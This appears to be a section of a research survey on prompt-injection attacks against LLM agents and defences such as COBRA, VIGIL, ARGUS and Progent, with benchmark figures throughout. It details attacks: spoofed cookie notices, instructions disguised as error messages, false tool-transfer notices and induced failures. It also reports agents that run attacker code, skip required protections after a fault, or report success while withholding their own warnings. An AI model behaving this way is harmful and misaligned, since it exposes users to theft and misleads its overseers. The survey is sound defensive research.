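| Ordinary software | AI agent | What they share | Published or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-flow graph | Plan | Each fixes in advance which steps can follow which | Published: Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, Foerster and colleagues |
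| Code already in the program | Tools the agent may already use | An attacker can misuse them without adding anything | Inferred |
| Coarse CFI | List of allowed tools | Each permits sequences that no normal run contains | Inferred |
| Data-only attack | Altered argument | Every step is permitted, but a value is false | Partly published: Foerster and colleagues distinguish control flow from data flow in agents |
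| Exception handler | Replanner | An error passes control to a component that may rely on the attacker's data | Inferred |

A list of allowed tools resembles coarse CFI. For the calendar assistant, the list would contain `calendar.read` and `email.write`. A planted instruction could then make the agent send a second email to someone else, because both tools are on the list. The fixed plan permits only one email to one address. Tool Filter is a similar defence to the list: a model selects the tools a task needs before the agent starts, and the agent loses access to the others. When Costa and colleagues tested it on the AgentDojo benchmark, successful injections fell from 152 to 20. As with coarse CFI, some attacks needed only the tools that were still available.

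The comparison is limited because a CFI check compares addresses or labels and doesn't depend on what the data means, whereas an agent relies on a language model to interpret text. An attacker usually needs a programming error to change a value in a program's memory, and a developer can fix that error. In the calendar example, the attacker can change the email as long as the agent reads a meeting description, which is part of its job. The plan also depends on a model's interpretation of the request. If the planner misinterprets the request or writes a plan that allows too much, the agent will still follow it.

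The comparison between exception handlers and replanners is the loosest. Programmers write exception handlers before the program runs, so an attacker who corrupts the stack can only influence which existing handler takes over. A replanner writes new steps, which creates a new graph. That makes it more like a browser that compiles a web page's script while running. The guarantee for the old plan doesn't carry over to the new one.

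### Branch steering

A plan with conditions gives attackers another target. Foerster and colleagues studied this in computer-use agents, which click and type on a screen and usually look at it before every action. To fix the plan beforehand, the planner has to anticipate what might appear, such as a login page, a cookie notice or a browser that is already open.

Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, instructs the planner, which never sees the screen, to build its program from repeated cycles of observing, verifying and acting. When the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. A second quarantined call checks the description against a condition from the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and returns true or false. The interpreter uses that answer to choose among branches the planner has already written.

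CaMeL-NOVA's plans are much larger than those for simpler agents. They contain 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches on average, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo tasks. About half of each CaMeL-NOVA plan consists of fallbacks that aren't used in a given run.

In branch steering, an attacker uses false data to make the agent take a harmful branch that the plan already permits. In one demonstration, the attacker controlled an advertisement on a web page and made it look like a cookie notice. The vision model classified the advertisement as a cookie notice, the interpreter took the branch for dismissing it, and the agent's click led to a website the attacker had chosen. The plan included the click because real cookie notices require one.

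Foerster and colleagues tested two defences against false observations. The first compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code, and it stopped the attack for one type of advertisement but not another. The second used independent models to check the answer, but it couldn't reliably distinguish fake notices from real ones without disrupting legitimate tasks. A separate attack, which altered an advertisement's pixels, got past even a strict version of the second defence that raised many false alarms. The researchers demonstrated these attacks against particular models and don't give a success rate across a broad set of tasks. They expect routine steps such as cookie notices to be the easiest to exploit, because nearly every browsing plan contains them. An attack on a money transfer might require the attacker to predict the plan's details and falsify several observations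 in a row.

### Limiting what each branch can do

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a defence that limits the consequences if the agent takes the wrong branch. It works in four steps.

1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved.
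2. A further model call, also made before the agent reads any untrusted data, gives each branch a list of permitted destinations and tools, with limits on the values it may send.
3. During execution, an interpreter follows the program and keeps track of which branch is active and which limits apply. Permissions from an earlier branch expire when the agent moves on.
4. Ordinary software intercepts every web request and every call to a tool over the Model Context Protocol, and blocks those that exceed the active branch's limits.

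COBRA checks the web request instead of the click because a click at the same point on the screen could open a preview or confirm a payment. If the task needs an important value that neither the user nor an authorized source has supplied, the planner asks the user for it before committing to the plan.

To test the defence, Zingrillo and colleagues built STEER-Bench, a set of 101 tasks that includes bank transfers, warehouse orders and changes to medication doses. Some tasks appear in several configurations, for a total of 199 attack cases. Agents without COBRA's extra features could run 74 of these cases. Attacks succeeded in 67 of the 74 against a ReAct agent (90.5%) and in 65 against CaMeL-NOVA (87.8%), so a fixed branching plan gave almost no protection on this benchmark. None of the 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA. When the researchers switched off the component that each group of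 attacks was meant to test, 174 succeeded. COBRA kept 97% of its utility on attack-free versions of the tasks and wrongly blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 cases.

The same team designed the defence and the benchmark, so the results on other researchers' benchmarks are useful. COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks across four of them. Most of the 23 it missed are cases it cannot detect even in principle. In 13, a compromised server received exactly the call that the user wanted and then did something harmful out of sight. The results also depended on how much information COBRA had about a website. All 14 attacks that misused a different function of a permitted site succeeded when COBRA had only a list of permitted sites, but it blocked all 14 when the researchers added a description of each site's functions.

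Because a model writes the limits, they can be wrong. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote the correct limits for 30 cases in advance and compared them with the planner's. The planner got 28 right, made one too strict and one loose enough to permit an unauthorized action. COBRA also doesn't establish whether the condition for a branch is true. It cannot check actions that bypass web requests and tool calls, such as a desktop program saving a file.

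Committing to a plan reduces utility, most clearly when the same model does all the work in both designs. The figures below are for 361 ordinary computer tasks, with up to five attempts at each.

| Models | ReAct | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 in every role | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Sonnet 5 in every role | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| UI-TARS, a small vision model, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |

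In the last row, COBRA did better because it used a much stronger model for planning. With equal models, it completed between a quarter and two fifths fewer tasks than ReAct.

### Why branches cannot replace replanning

Xiang and colleagues object that branches written in advance cannot cover every failure or stop attackers from choosing which path the agent takes. The experiments with computer-use agents are relevant to both objections.

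Foerster and colleagues tested advance planning on 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work. Within three attempts, the agent solved 11 tasks when the planner received only general instructions and 35 when it received NOVA's instructions to verify each condition and write fallbacks. The researchers conclude that many computer tasks need less live feedback than they appear to.

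Their headline figure, that fixed plans keep up to 57% of a leading model's performance, counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. It comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could apparently solve when it was free to look at the screen before each action. Fixed plans solved 62 of them by that measure, but only 31, or 28%, on a single attempt. A user who wants an agent to send an email or buy a ticket usually can't let it try five times.

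The number of possible paths also grows quickly. A plan with $k$ independent yes-or-no conditions has up to $2^k$ paths, so ten conditions allow as many as 1,024. Branches can share code, so the planner doesn't have to write out every path, but it still has to account for every condition in advance. Foerster and colleagues found that weaker planners left out fallbacks for unexpected screens, and that vague tasks required many more branches.

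In the sales example, the planner could write a branch in advance for the retired billing endpoint. If the server returned code 410, a quarantined model would find the new address in the documentation, and the agent would repeat the request there. This would work without replanning, but it would let whoever wrote the documentation choose where the agent sends its request. A limit like COBRA's could confine the request to the billing company's own site. The branch wouldn't help if the server required a new kind of login. Each fallback added to a plan is another branch that an attacker might steer the agent into, unless something limits what the branch can do.

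### How many tasks need a new plan

How much a fixed plan limits an agent depends on how often tasks require something the planner couldn't foresee. Most estimates come from the benchmark introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). Its 97 user tasks take place in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack (a messaging service), a bank and a travel service. The benchmark pairs them with injection tasks, which are attacker goals such as stealing a security code. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports 629 pairs in the first version, and *SecOPD* (2026) reports 949 in version 1.2.1.

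The benchmark measures how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack (utility under attack), and how often the attacker succeeds. The agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) identified a flaw that makes utility under attack lower than it should be. The planted text sometimes replaces information that the task needs, such as the contents of a bill, so no agent could complete the task.

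One count finds that 6 of the 97 tasks need a plan that changes, and another finds that 20 depend on data. The two use different criteria. Costa and colleagues, whose classification gives the higher number, use a formal definition. Let $D$ be the set of possible starting contents of the mailbox, bank account and other data, and let $S(d)$ be the set of action sequences that solve the task when those contents are $d$. A task is data independent if

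$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing$,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data contains. The sequence may pass results from one call to the next as variables. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent, because the calls are the same for any inbox. Checking those emails for a meeting request and creating a calendar event if there is one is data dependent, because some inboxes require an extra call. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks by hand and found that 5% of the workspace tasks were data dependent, as were 10% of the travel tasks and more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks. *Trident* (2026) gives the total as 20.

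The figure of 6 comes from *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which counts tasks in which the agent discovers what it has to do only after it has begun. Paying a bill from a named file doesn't qualify, because the planner can predict from the request that the agent will read the file and then send money. The meeting task wouldn't need a new plan either, since a planner can write "if there is a request, create the event" before it sees any email. A fixed plan with a branch can therefore handle some tasks that depend on data, which probably explains most of the gap between the two counts.

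*Trident* points out that, by either count, a defence can do well on AgentDojo without ever replanning. Even so, hiding data from the planner reduces the number of tasks it completes. Costa and colleagues tested a strict planner that could pass tool results along as variables but could neither read them nor ask a quarantined model about them. With GPT-4o it completed 38% to 57% of tasks, depending on the setting, while an unrestricted planner completed 70% to 99%. The strict planner blocked every injection they judged genuine. Some of its tasks counted as completed only because it guessed a value it couldn't see or because the benchmark accepted an incomplete result.

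### Results on tasks that require replanning

Li, Wen and colleagues built AgentDyn to test defences on tasks that cannot be fully planned in advance. It has 60 user tasks, divided equally among shopping, managing software on GitHub and daily life. Pairing them with 28 injection tasks gives 560 attack cases. A task averages 7.1 steps and about three applications, compared with 3.5 and 1.4 in AgentDojo. Each task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. Injections appear only where an outsider could plausibly put them, for example in an advertising banner but not in the main text of an honest person's website.

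The table shows the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a model in its own right.

| Defence | How it works | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool call | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as untrusted | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
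| ProtectAI | Filters out suspicious tool results | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious tool results | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters out suspicious tool results | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Selects the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Runs a program written at the start | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
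| Progent | Updates rules on tool access during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans at the start, then checks departures from the plan | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. Its attack success rate of zero is weak evidence that it resists attacks, because an agent that completes no tasks also gives attackers few opportunities. Tool Filter failed because it removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but were needed later. DRIFT, which can accept steps that weren't in its original plan, kept the most utility of the four system-level designs at the bottom of the table.

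CaMeL scored zero partly because the researchers included only tasks that require dynamic planning. The result therefore shows how a fixed plan performs on such tasks, not how often they arise in practice. The researchers also ran CaMeL from its official code, without the elaborate fallbacks that helped so much on OSWorld. Better planning instructions might recover some of the tasks.

Two other choices affect how far the results apply. Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so the researchers instructed them to finish every task without asking. This rules out the kind of question COBRA uses to fill gaps in a plan. All the attacks used the same generic template, which Li, Wen and colleagues consider fairly weak against the newest models, so the benchmark is better evidence about utility than about security.

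The ProtectAI and PIGuard filters often misclassified helpful instructions as attacks and removed text that the agent needed. For example, a request to log in before paying is an instruction from an outsider, but the agent has to follow it to complete the purchase. If the planner didn't predict the login page, a fixed plan has no step for it.

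## How failures let untrusted data influence the next plan

An attacker can influence a revised plan by disguising an instruction as an error, misreporting what failed, or causing a real failure that the planner has to handle. The sales agent with the retired billing endpoint shows how these differ. The agent requests last week's invoices, the server returns "410 Gone", and the planner rewrites the remaining steps.

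An attacker who controls what the server returns can disguise an instruction in the error message by presenting an unrelated action, such as sending a file to a stranger, as a requirement for getting the invoices. If the planner follows the message, the new plan will include an unnecessary step.

An error message can change the plan by stating a false fact, without including any instruction. If the message gives the attacker's address as the new location of the invoices, the planner infers that it should send the request there. A legitimate server whose endpoint had moved could return the same kind of message.

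An attacker can influence the next plan by causing a failure, without writing anything the planner reads. For example, the original plan may check whether the user is allowed to see invoices before fetching them, and the attacker may overload the service that performs the check. The planner then receives an accurate failure report. It can wait or look for another way to check. It could also fetch the invoices without checking, which would remove a safeguard.

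| Influence | What the attacker controls | What is false | Where the harmful step comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised instruction | Text in the failure report | Usually the error itself | The attacker's text |
| False fact | Text in the failure report | The stated cause or remedy | The planner's reasoning from the claim |
| Induced failure | Whether a service works | Nothing | The planner's choice of detour |

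Disguised instructions and false facts can overlap, since an error message that recommends a backup tool both makes a claim and suggests an action. The distinction still matters for defence because a filter that scans for commands may catch a disguised instruction but will miss an induced failure, which contains no command.

### Instructions disguised as errors

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025), Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested disguised instructions on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three software frameworks for running teams of agents. One AutoGen set-up was Magentic-One, whose Orchestrator reads reports from worker agents and revises the plan when the workers stall. The attacker controlled only a file or web page that the user asked the system to read. Its text looked like an access error that could be bypassed by running a program. That program would have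 given the attacker control of the computer.

Nothing had failed, since the agent assigned to read the page had read it successfully and passed the text on faithfully. The orchestrator mistook the text for a report on the state of the task and told the code-running agent to run the program. Triedman and colleagues call the reading agent a confused deputy, meaning a component with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into using it on the outsider's behalf. They distinguish the data that agents produce from metadata, such as status reports and error messages, which the orchestrator uses to decide which agent acts next. The attack passes off data as metadata.

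The table shows the share of runs in which Magentic-One executed the attacker's program. Each figure for files and web pages is based on 60 runs. For comparison, the last column gives the average rate at which the AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT systems complied when the user openly asked for malicious code.

| Model | Malicious file | Malicious web page | Open request from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
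| GPT-4o | 97% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 88% | 6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 88% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 33% | 41% |

GPT-4o never complied with the open request, but it executed the program in more than half of the runs when the request was presented as an error. In some CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator without passing the warnings on. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code.

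Older prompt injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. Triedman and colleagues conclude that false errors exploit a different weakness, but they tried only three of these templates, and the contrast may partly reflect how weak those were. The results also varied a lot with the set-up. Against MetaGPT, the malicious file worked in at most 8% of runs with any model, but the web page worked in 90% of runs with GPT-4o. All four models date from 2024, so the figures are better evidence of how the attack works than of today's risk.

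*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models with working tools connected over the Model Context Protocol, where the attacker runs one of the tool servers. In the false-error category, a malicious tool returns a made-up error and makes its result conditional on the agent taking a harmful action, such as altering stored data. The researchers then checked the agent's workspace for the harm. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases on average, but rates varied widely between models: 85% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 66% for Claude Sonnet 4, 19% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.3% for GPT-5.

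Zhang and colleagues report that more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, partly because an agent has to be good at using tools to carry out the attacker's task. GPT-5 is an exception, at least for false errors, since it still completed 84% of user tasks across the benchmark's attacks. But the attack on GPT-5 succeeded in 49% of cases when the instruction was planted in a tool's description, which an agent reads before it makes any call.

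### Whether errors persuade more than ordinary results

An agent that has just failed needs to know what to do next, so it might trust an error more than an ordinary tool result. *VATS* (Patel and Pai, 2026) tested this with a malicious search tool that returned the same instruction either in an error or in a successful result. The instruction was meant to make the agent email workspace data to an outsider. On average, the models complied 50% of the time when the instruction was in an error and 16.7% of the time when it was in a successful result.

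These percentages come from very few cases. The researchers tried one error and three successful results on each of four models. The models obeyed the error in two of four cases and the successful results in two of twelve. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 obeyed only the error, GPT-5.5 obeyed neither, and Qwen3-Coder obeyed two of the successful results but not the error. The researchers then reworded the error until every model had obeyed at least one version. They didn't do the same for the successful results, so this part of the study cannot show that errors are more persuasive.

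A larger test in *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points slightly the other way. Its benchmark, SIREN, expands AgentDojo to 496 tools and makes some calls fail at random. In 150 cases, a tool returns a false error with recovery steps that lead to the attacker's tool. In another 272, an apparently successful result contains an instruction. Against an undefended ReAct agent using Qwen3-max, the false errors succeeded in 67% of cases and the instructions in successful results in 75%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 49% and 57%. The instructions differed between the two groups, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error format either. Both studies show that agents act on false errors, but they leave open whether presenting an instruction as an error makes it more effective.

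The position of an instruction may matter as much as its form. *Where You Inject Matters* (October 2026) found that instructions in tool results succeeded 11.7 percentage points more often at the end of the text than at the start. The study attributes this to recency, because text at the end is closer to the agent's next action. A failure report may well be the last thing a planner reads before it writes the new steps.

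### Defences against false errors

Lin and colleagues also designed VIGIL, a defence that lets an agent consider other ways to finish a task but checks each one before the agent acts on it.

1. A model reads only the user's request and derives a rough workflow and a set of limits. For a travel booking, one limit might be that payments may go only to merchants.
2. Another component rewrites tool descriptions and results as neutral statements, removing commands and claims of urgency.
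3. The agent uses the rewritten text to work out several possible sequences of actions without carrying them out.
4. A model checks whether each sequence respects the limits and whether the request actually requires it. If a sequence fails the check, the agent goes back and tries another.

The table shows how VIGIL and some earlier defences performed on the 150 false errors. Utility counts only runs in which the agent completed the user's task and avoided the attack. MELON runs the agent again with the user's request masked and looks for tool calls that don't depend on that request.

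| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3-max | Utility, Qwen3-max | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 13.3% | 48.7% | 8.7% |
| Spotlighting | 60.0% | 8.0% | 52.0% | 9.3% |
| Tool Filter | 43.3% | 4.7% | 18.7% | 7.3% |
| MELON | 12.0% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 9.3% |
| DRIFT | 13.3% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 14.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| VIGIL | 3.3% | 14.7% | 2.7% | 12.7% |

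CaMeL's fixed plan stopped every attack, but the agent could hardly ever recover from the error and finish the task. VIGIL stopped nearly all of them and completed more tasks, though still only about one in seven. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, DRIFT did about as well. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from finishing its task would succeed most of the time against any of these systems.

Lin and colleagues switched off VIGIL's parts one at a time. Removing the final check raised the overall success rate of their attacks through tools from 8% to 45%, and removing the search for alternative sequences lowered utility from 28% to 9%. They acknowledge that the search can require a lot of computation, and that limits derived from the first request may not suit tasks whose goals emerge along the way (as in AgentDyn).

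### False facts about what failed

A planner can reject every suspicious command and still base its plan on a false claim, even if its reasoning is correct. In branch steering, a false observation selects a branch that the planner has already written. Replanning gives the attacker more influence over the plan because a false claim can shape the new steps the planner writes.

MCP Security Bench includes a similar attack called Tool Transfer, in which a malicious tool claims that another tool has replaced it, and the second tool does the harm. The researchers tested it only in combination with an attack in which the second tool asks for information it doesn't need. The combination succeeded in 54% of cases on average and in 75% for GPT-5, which had ignored almost every false error with a harmful instruction. This attack had an easier goal, however. Once GPT-5 had switched tools, it was likely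 to comply, since it gave away unnecessary information in 99% of cases when a tool simply asked for it. The comparison still suggests that a model can be good at ignoring commands in errors and yet accept a false notice about which tool to use.

An error message can greatly change an agent's behaviour just by stating a fact. In Xu and Wu's experiment with honest errors, agents recovered 59% of the time when the message said only "Operation failed," but 5% of the time when it said that a call had hit a rate limit and suggested nothing. Stopping is a reasonable response to a real rate limit. But an agent has no obvious way to tell a true report from a false one, so an attacker could probably stop it with a single plausible sentence.

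How long a false fact affects the agent depends on what the agent learns later. *SSCBench* (2026), a benchmark that inserts faults into agents' tool calls, distinguishes between errors that a later call reveals before the agent acts on them, errors revealed only afterward, and errors never revealed. The sales agent might notice that the billing company's official documentation gives a different address, but by then it may have already sent its login details to the attacker's server.

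### Planner or executor

These attacks cause harm by reaching the planner, and *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) roughly measures whether that is worse than reaching the executor. The researchers gave 84 user tasks from AgentDojo to a planner and an executor that work in a loop, with the planner revising its instructions as results come in. They added the attacker's text to messages at different points and measured how often the agents carried out a harmful action.

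| Where the attacker's text enters | GPT agents | Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's initial input | 82% | 89% |
| Planner's instructions to the executor | 61% | 85% |
| Executor's report back to the planner | 76% | 78% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that compromising the planner does more harm, because a bad plan affects every later step. The evidence for this is mixed. When they changed the agents' standing instructions instead of the messages, attacks on the planner succeeded more often with the GPT models (84% versus 71%), but with Gemini both success rates were 85%.

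The executor's report to the planner is the closest match in PEAR to a failure report. PEAR classes corrupting this report as an attack on the executor, although the planner reads it. With the GPT models, this attack did more harm than corrupting the planner's instructions to the executor, but with Gemini it did less.

PEAR's attacker is unusually powerful because it can write directly into messages between the two agents, whereas the author of a web page depends on the executor to pass the text along. The same GPT and Gemini agents also showed little resistance when the user openly requested the harmful actions, carrying out about 85% of them.

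Dong and colleagues also tested agents with and without a record of earlier steps. With GPT-5 as planner and GPT-5 mini as executor, utility was 87% when only the planner had the record and 70% when neither agent did. Giving the executor the record as well made no clear difference. The planner therefore needs the execution history more than the executor does, but reading it exposes the planner to anything an attacker has managed to put there.

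### How well current models resist

Some recent results are much more encouraging than those for the 2024 models. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) tested agents that write a plan, criticize it and revise it. Instructions planted in tool outputs achieved the attacker's goal in two of 110 runs (1.8%), while attacks that directly altered the plan succeeded 48.3% of the time. Wang concludes that these agents are fairly robust to contaminated observations and that their main weakness is the planning phase.

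The two figures differ partly because the attackers had different capabilities. The attacker who altered the plan could restore the harmful step after every revision, so the agent had little chance of removing it. The attacker who wrote tool outputs used four fixed templates, which posed as system updates, user clarifications or follow-up tasks, but never as explanations of why a step had failed. Wang's result is good evidence that current planners don't automatically obey text in tool results, but weaker evidence about how they respond to false errors.

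Patel and Pai tried their false errors on two coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Both refused to follow the instructions in the errors and flagged them as attempts to steal data, although the underlying models had followed some of these instructions when tested directly. Patel and Pai credit the agents' standing instructions and their rules about which commands need the user's approval. Both agents also had their own search function, so they could work around the malicious search tool's error without following its advice. An agent with no alternative might have been more likely to comply.

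A low attack success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognized the attacks. In *Where You Inject Matters*, GPT-5.4 explicitly rejected the planted instruction in a third of the failed attacks and ignored it in the rest. GPT-4o explicitly rejected it in only 0.7%. GPT-5.4 also followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times as often when it was in a code repository's documentation as when the same instruction was placed elsewhere. A model that ignores planted text without explicitly rejecting it may behave differently when the text is in another place.

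GPT-5.5 is the newest OpenAI model in these attack tests. Xu and Wu tested the later GPT-6 models, but without an attacker. The unusable command nearly always stopped GPT-6 Astra from recovering but lowered GPT-5.5's recovery rate by only 18 percentage points. Xu and Wu note that, according to OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 give written instructions more weight than earlier models did. This doesn't necessarily make the newer models easier to attack, because a harmful request may trigger safety training that a harmless one doesn't. But the wording of an error still strongly affects their behavior.

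### Real failures that remove safeguards

Even a model that ignored every planted instruction could drop a safeguard after a real failure. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can only make a protective service fail temporarily, and cannot change the user's request, the tools or the evidence that a check took place. The attacker could cause such a failure by controlling another application that shares a limited quota with the agent and using up the quota. The agent's virus scanner might then stop responding while its upload tool still works.

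The researchers tested seven models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini, two from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen series. They gave the models 12 types of task with explicit safety requirements. The agent had to copy a file before changing it, scan a file and confirm authorization before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. The researchers judged each run by the actual files, uploads and queries, not by what the agent reported.

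| Condition | Runs | Acted without a required protection | Dropped a protection after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 251 | 33.5% | – |
| Fault at a random step | 247 | 37.2% | 3.6% |
| Fault in the protective service | 249 | 49.4% | 16.5% |

Agents still completed the user's task in 39 of the 50 runs in which they dropped a protection after a fault. A benchmark that measured only task completion would count those 39 runs as successes. Faults in the protective service caused agents to drop a protection least often in file tasks (9.5%) and most often in database queries (22.2%).

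But agents also skipped protections in a third of the runs without faults, so recovery accounts for only part of the problem. Results also varied widely between models. Faults in the protective service raised Qwen Plus's rate of unprotected actions by 58 percentage points, while DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in all 36 of its runs. GPT-4.1 mini ignored the protections from the outset in most of its runs, so in those runs a fault could not cause it to drop them. Most of the models are small or more than a year old, so these rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

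A follow-up with four models and 1,296 runs examined what the agents did after learning of the failure. Agents always dropped protections in a new response written after the failure report, so the cause was replanning, not a call already under way. They did so nearly as often when the report stated that the check had failed (43 of 143 runs) as when it described the outcome as unknown (48 of 142). In 68 runs, they went ahead even after a tool had verified a signed statement that the protection was not in place. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped protections more often with repeated failures, in 7 of 36 runs after one failure and in 20 of 36 when the service could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such trend.

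Return-oriented programming (ROP) also causes harm through a sequence of individually legitimate steps. The upload is a normal part of the agent's job and uses a permitted tool. It becomes harmful because the scan didn't come first, so checking tools against an allowlist won't catch the problem. An ROP attacker chooses every fragment and its place in the sequence, but the attacker in Ma and colleagues' study breaks one step and leaves the rest to the planner, without being able to rely on a particular result. The exception attacks that Duta and colleagues demonstrated are more similar, because an error also makes the program exit by a path that skips the check.

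### Keeping safeguards when the route changes

Ma and colleagues propose a defence called ARGUS, which attaches each safety requirement to the action that needs it instead of to a step in the plan. The plan can then change without removing the requirement. Before an action $a_t$, the system works out which requirements are still unmet:

$U_t = \{\, o \in O(P, a_t, s_t) \mid \neg \text{Valid}(o, E_t, s_t) \,\}$

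Here $P$ is a set of rules written by the agent's developer or operator, $s_t$ is the current state of files and permissions, and $E_t$ is the trusted evidence collected so far. $O$ gives the requirements that apply to the action. The action may proceed only if $U_t$ is empty. For an upload, the evidence of a scan applies to one exact version of the file, so editing the file afterwards makes the scan invalid. The agent can use any scanner that produces acceptable evidence, so it doesn't have to wait for the original one.

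An agent can also submit a recovery plan for ARGUS to test on copies of the files and records. This catches mistakes in the order of steps, such as backing up a file after changing it. ARGUS then checks the requirements again immediately before each real action, because a file or permission may have changed since the test.

Ma and colleagues tested four models with no defence, with a gate that only blocked unprotected actions, and with the same gate plus trusted guidance on how to recover. Agents acted without protection 97 times in the 288 runs with no defence, and never in the 576 runs with either version of the gate. A correctly built gate should block every unprotected action, so the more informative result is how many tasks the agents finished after the protective service failed. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with the gate alone and 21 of 33 with added guidance. DeepSeek Flash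 improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly all its tasks with or without guidance.

The trial runs on copies probably contributed little to these gains, because agents executed only 21 approved recovery plans in the whole experiment. Most of the benefit seems to have come from telling the agent which requirement was unmet and how to meet it legitimately.

A further test used scripted actions instead of a model and changed the user's permissions after a plan was approved but before it was executed. The basic design allowed all 112 actions that relied on permissions no longer in force. A version that checked current permissions before each action blocked all 112. ARGUS protects only the tools that pass through its gate, and it enforces only written requirements.

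## Checking revised plans against rules or with a second model

ARGUS enforces safety requirements that people wrote before the task began. Other defences have a language model write the rules for each task. The agent can still change its plan, and the defence then checks the new plan or the resulting actions.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a list of permitted tool calls and updates the list as results come in. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to judge actions that depart from the initial plan. *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) compares the agent's actions with those of a separate planner that receives no outside data. ControlValve (Jha and colleagues, 2026), a defence for teams of agents, limits which agents can act and in what order.

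| Defence | What the checker reads | Who writes the rules | Can the rules change during the task? | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | The proposed call and the current rules | A model, from the request and tool descriptions; people can add fixed rules | Yes, but new permissions need approval | By default, the agent learns the reason and tries something else |
| DRIFT | The request, the planned series of functions and the actual one | A model, from the request | Yes, approved departures join the plan | The system asks the user |
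| PlanGuard | The request, the expected calls, the proposed call and the agent's stated reasoning | A model, from the request and tool descriptions | No | The call doesn't run |
| ControlValve | The next agent, its instructions and the context | A model, from the task | No | The system chooses another permitted agent |

### Rules that change with the results

Shi and colleagues illustrate Progent with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. At first, the rules permit only a search for that email. The task on the list is to send a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs permission to read emails, look up the user's Slack name and send a Slack message. Once the agent has found the name, the rules allow Slack messages only to that account. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger,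 which would require another permission.

Progent updates its rules in four steps.

1. After a tool call, a model reads the user's request, the tool descriptions and the call, but not the result. It decides whether the rules might need to change.
2. If so, a model reads the result as well and proposes new rules.
3. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the new rules with the old ones.
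4. If the new rules permit nothing that the old ones didn't, they take effect automatically. Otherwise they need approval.

Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that the rules $P$ permit. New rules $P'$ take effect without approval only if

$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$.

An update fails this test if it adds even one permission, no matter how many it removes. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow between approvals, even if an attacker fully controls the model that proposes the updates.

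The solver reads only the rules, so planted text cannot influence it. But it has no information about what the task requires, so it treats reading the recent emails and forwarding the inbox to a stranger the same way, as actions that need new permissions. The person or program that approves additions has to distinguish them.

Automatically narrowing the rules can also do harm. If an attacker made the lookup return the wrong Slack name, the new rules could permit messages only to that account and block messages to the user. The solver would accept the change because the old rules already allowed messages to anyone.

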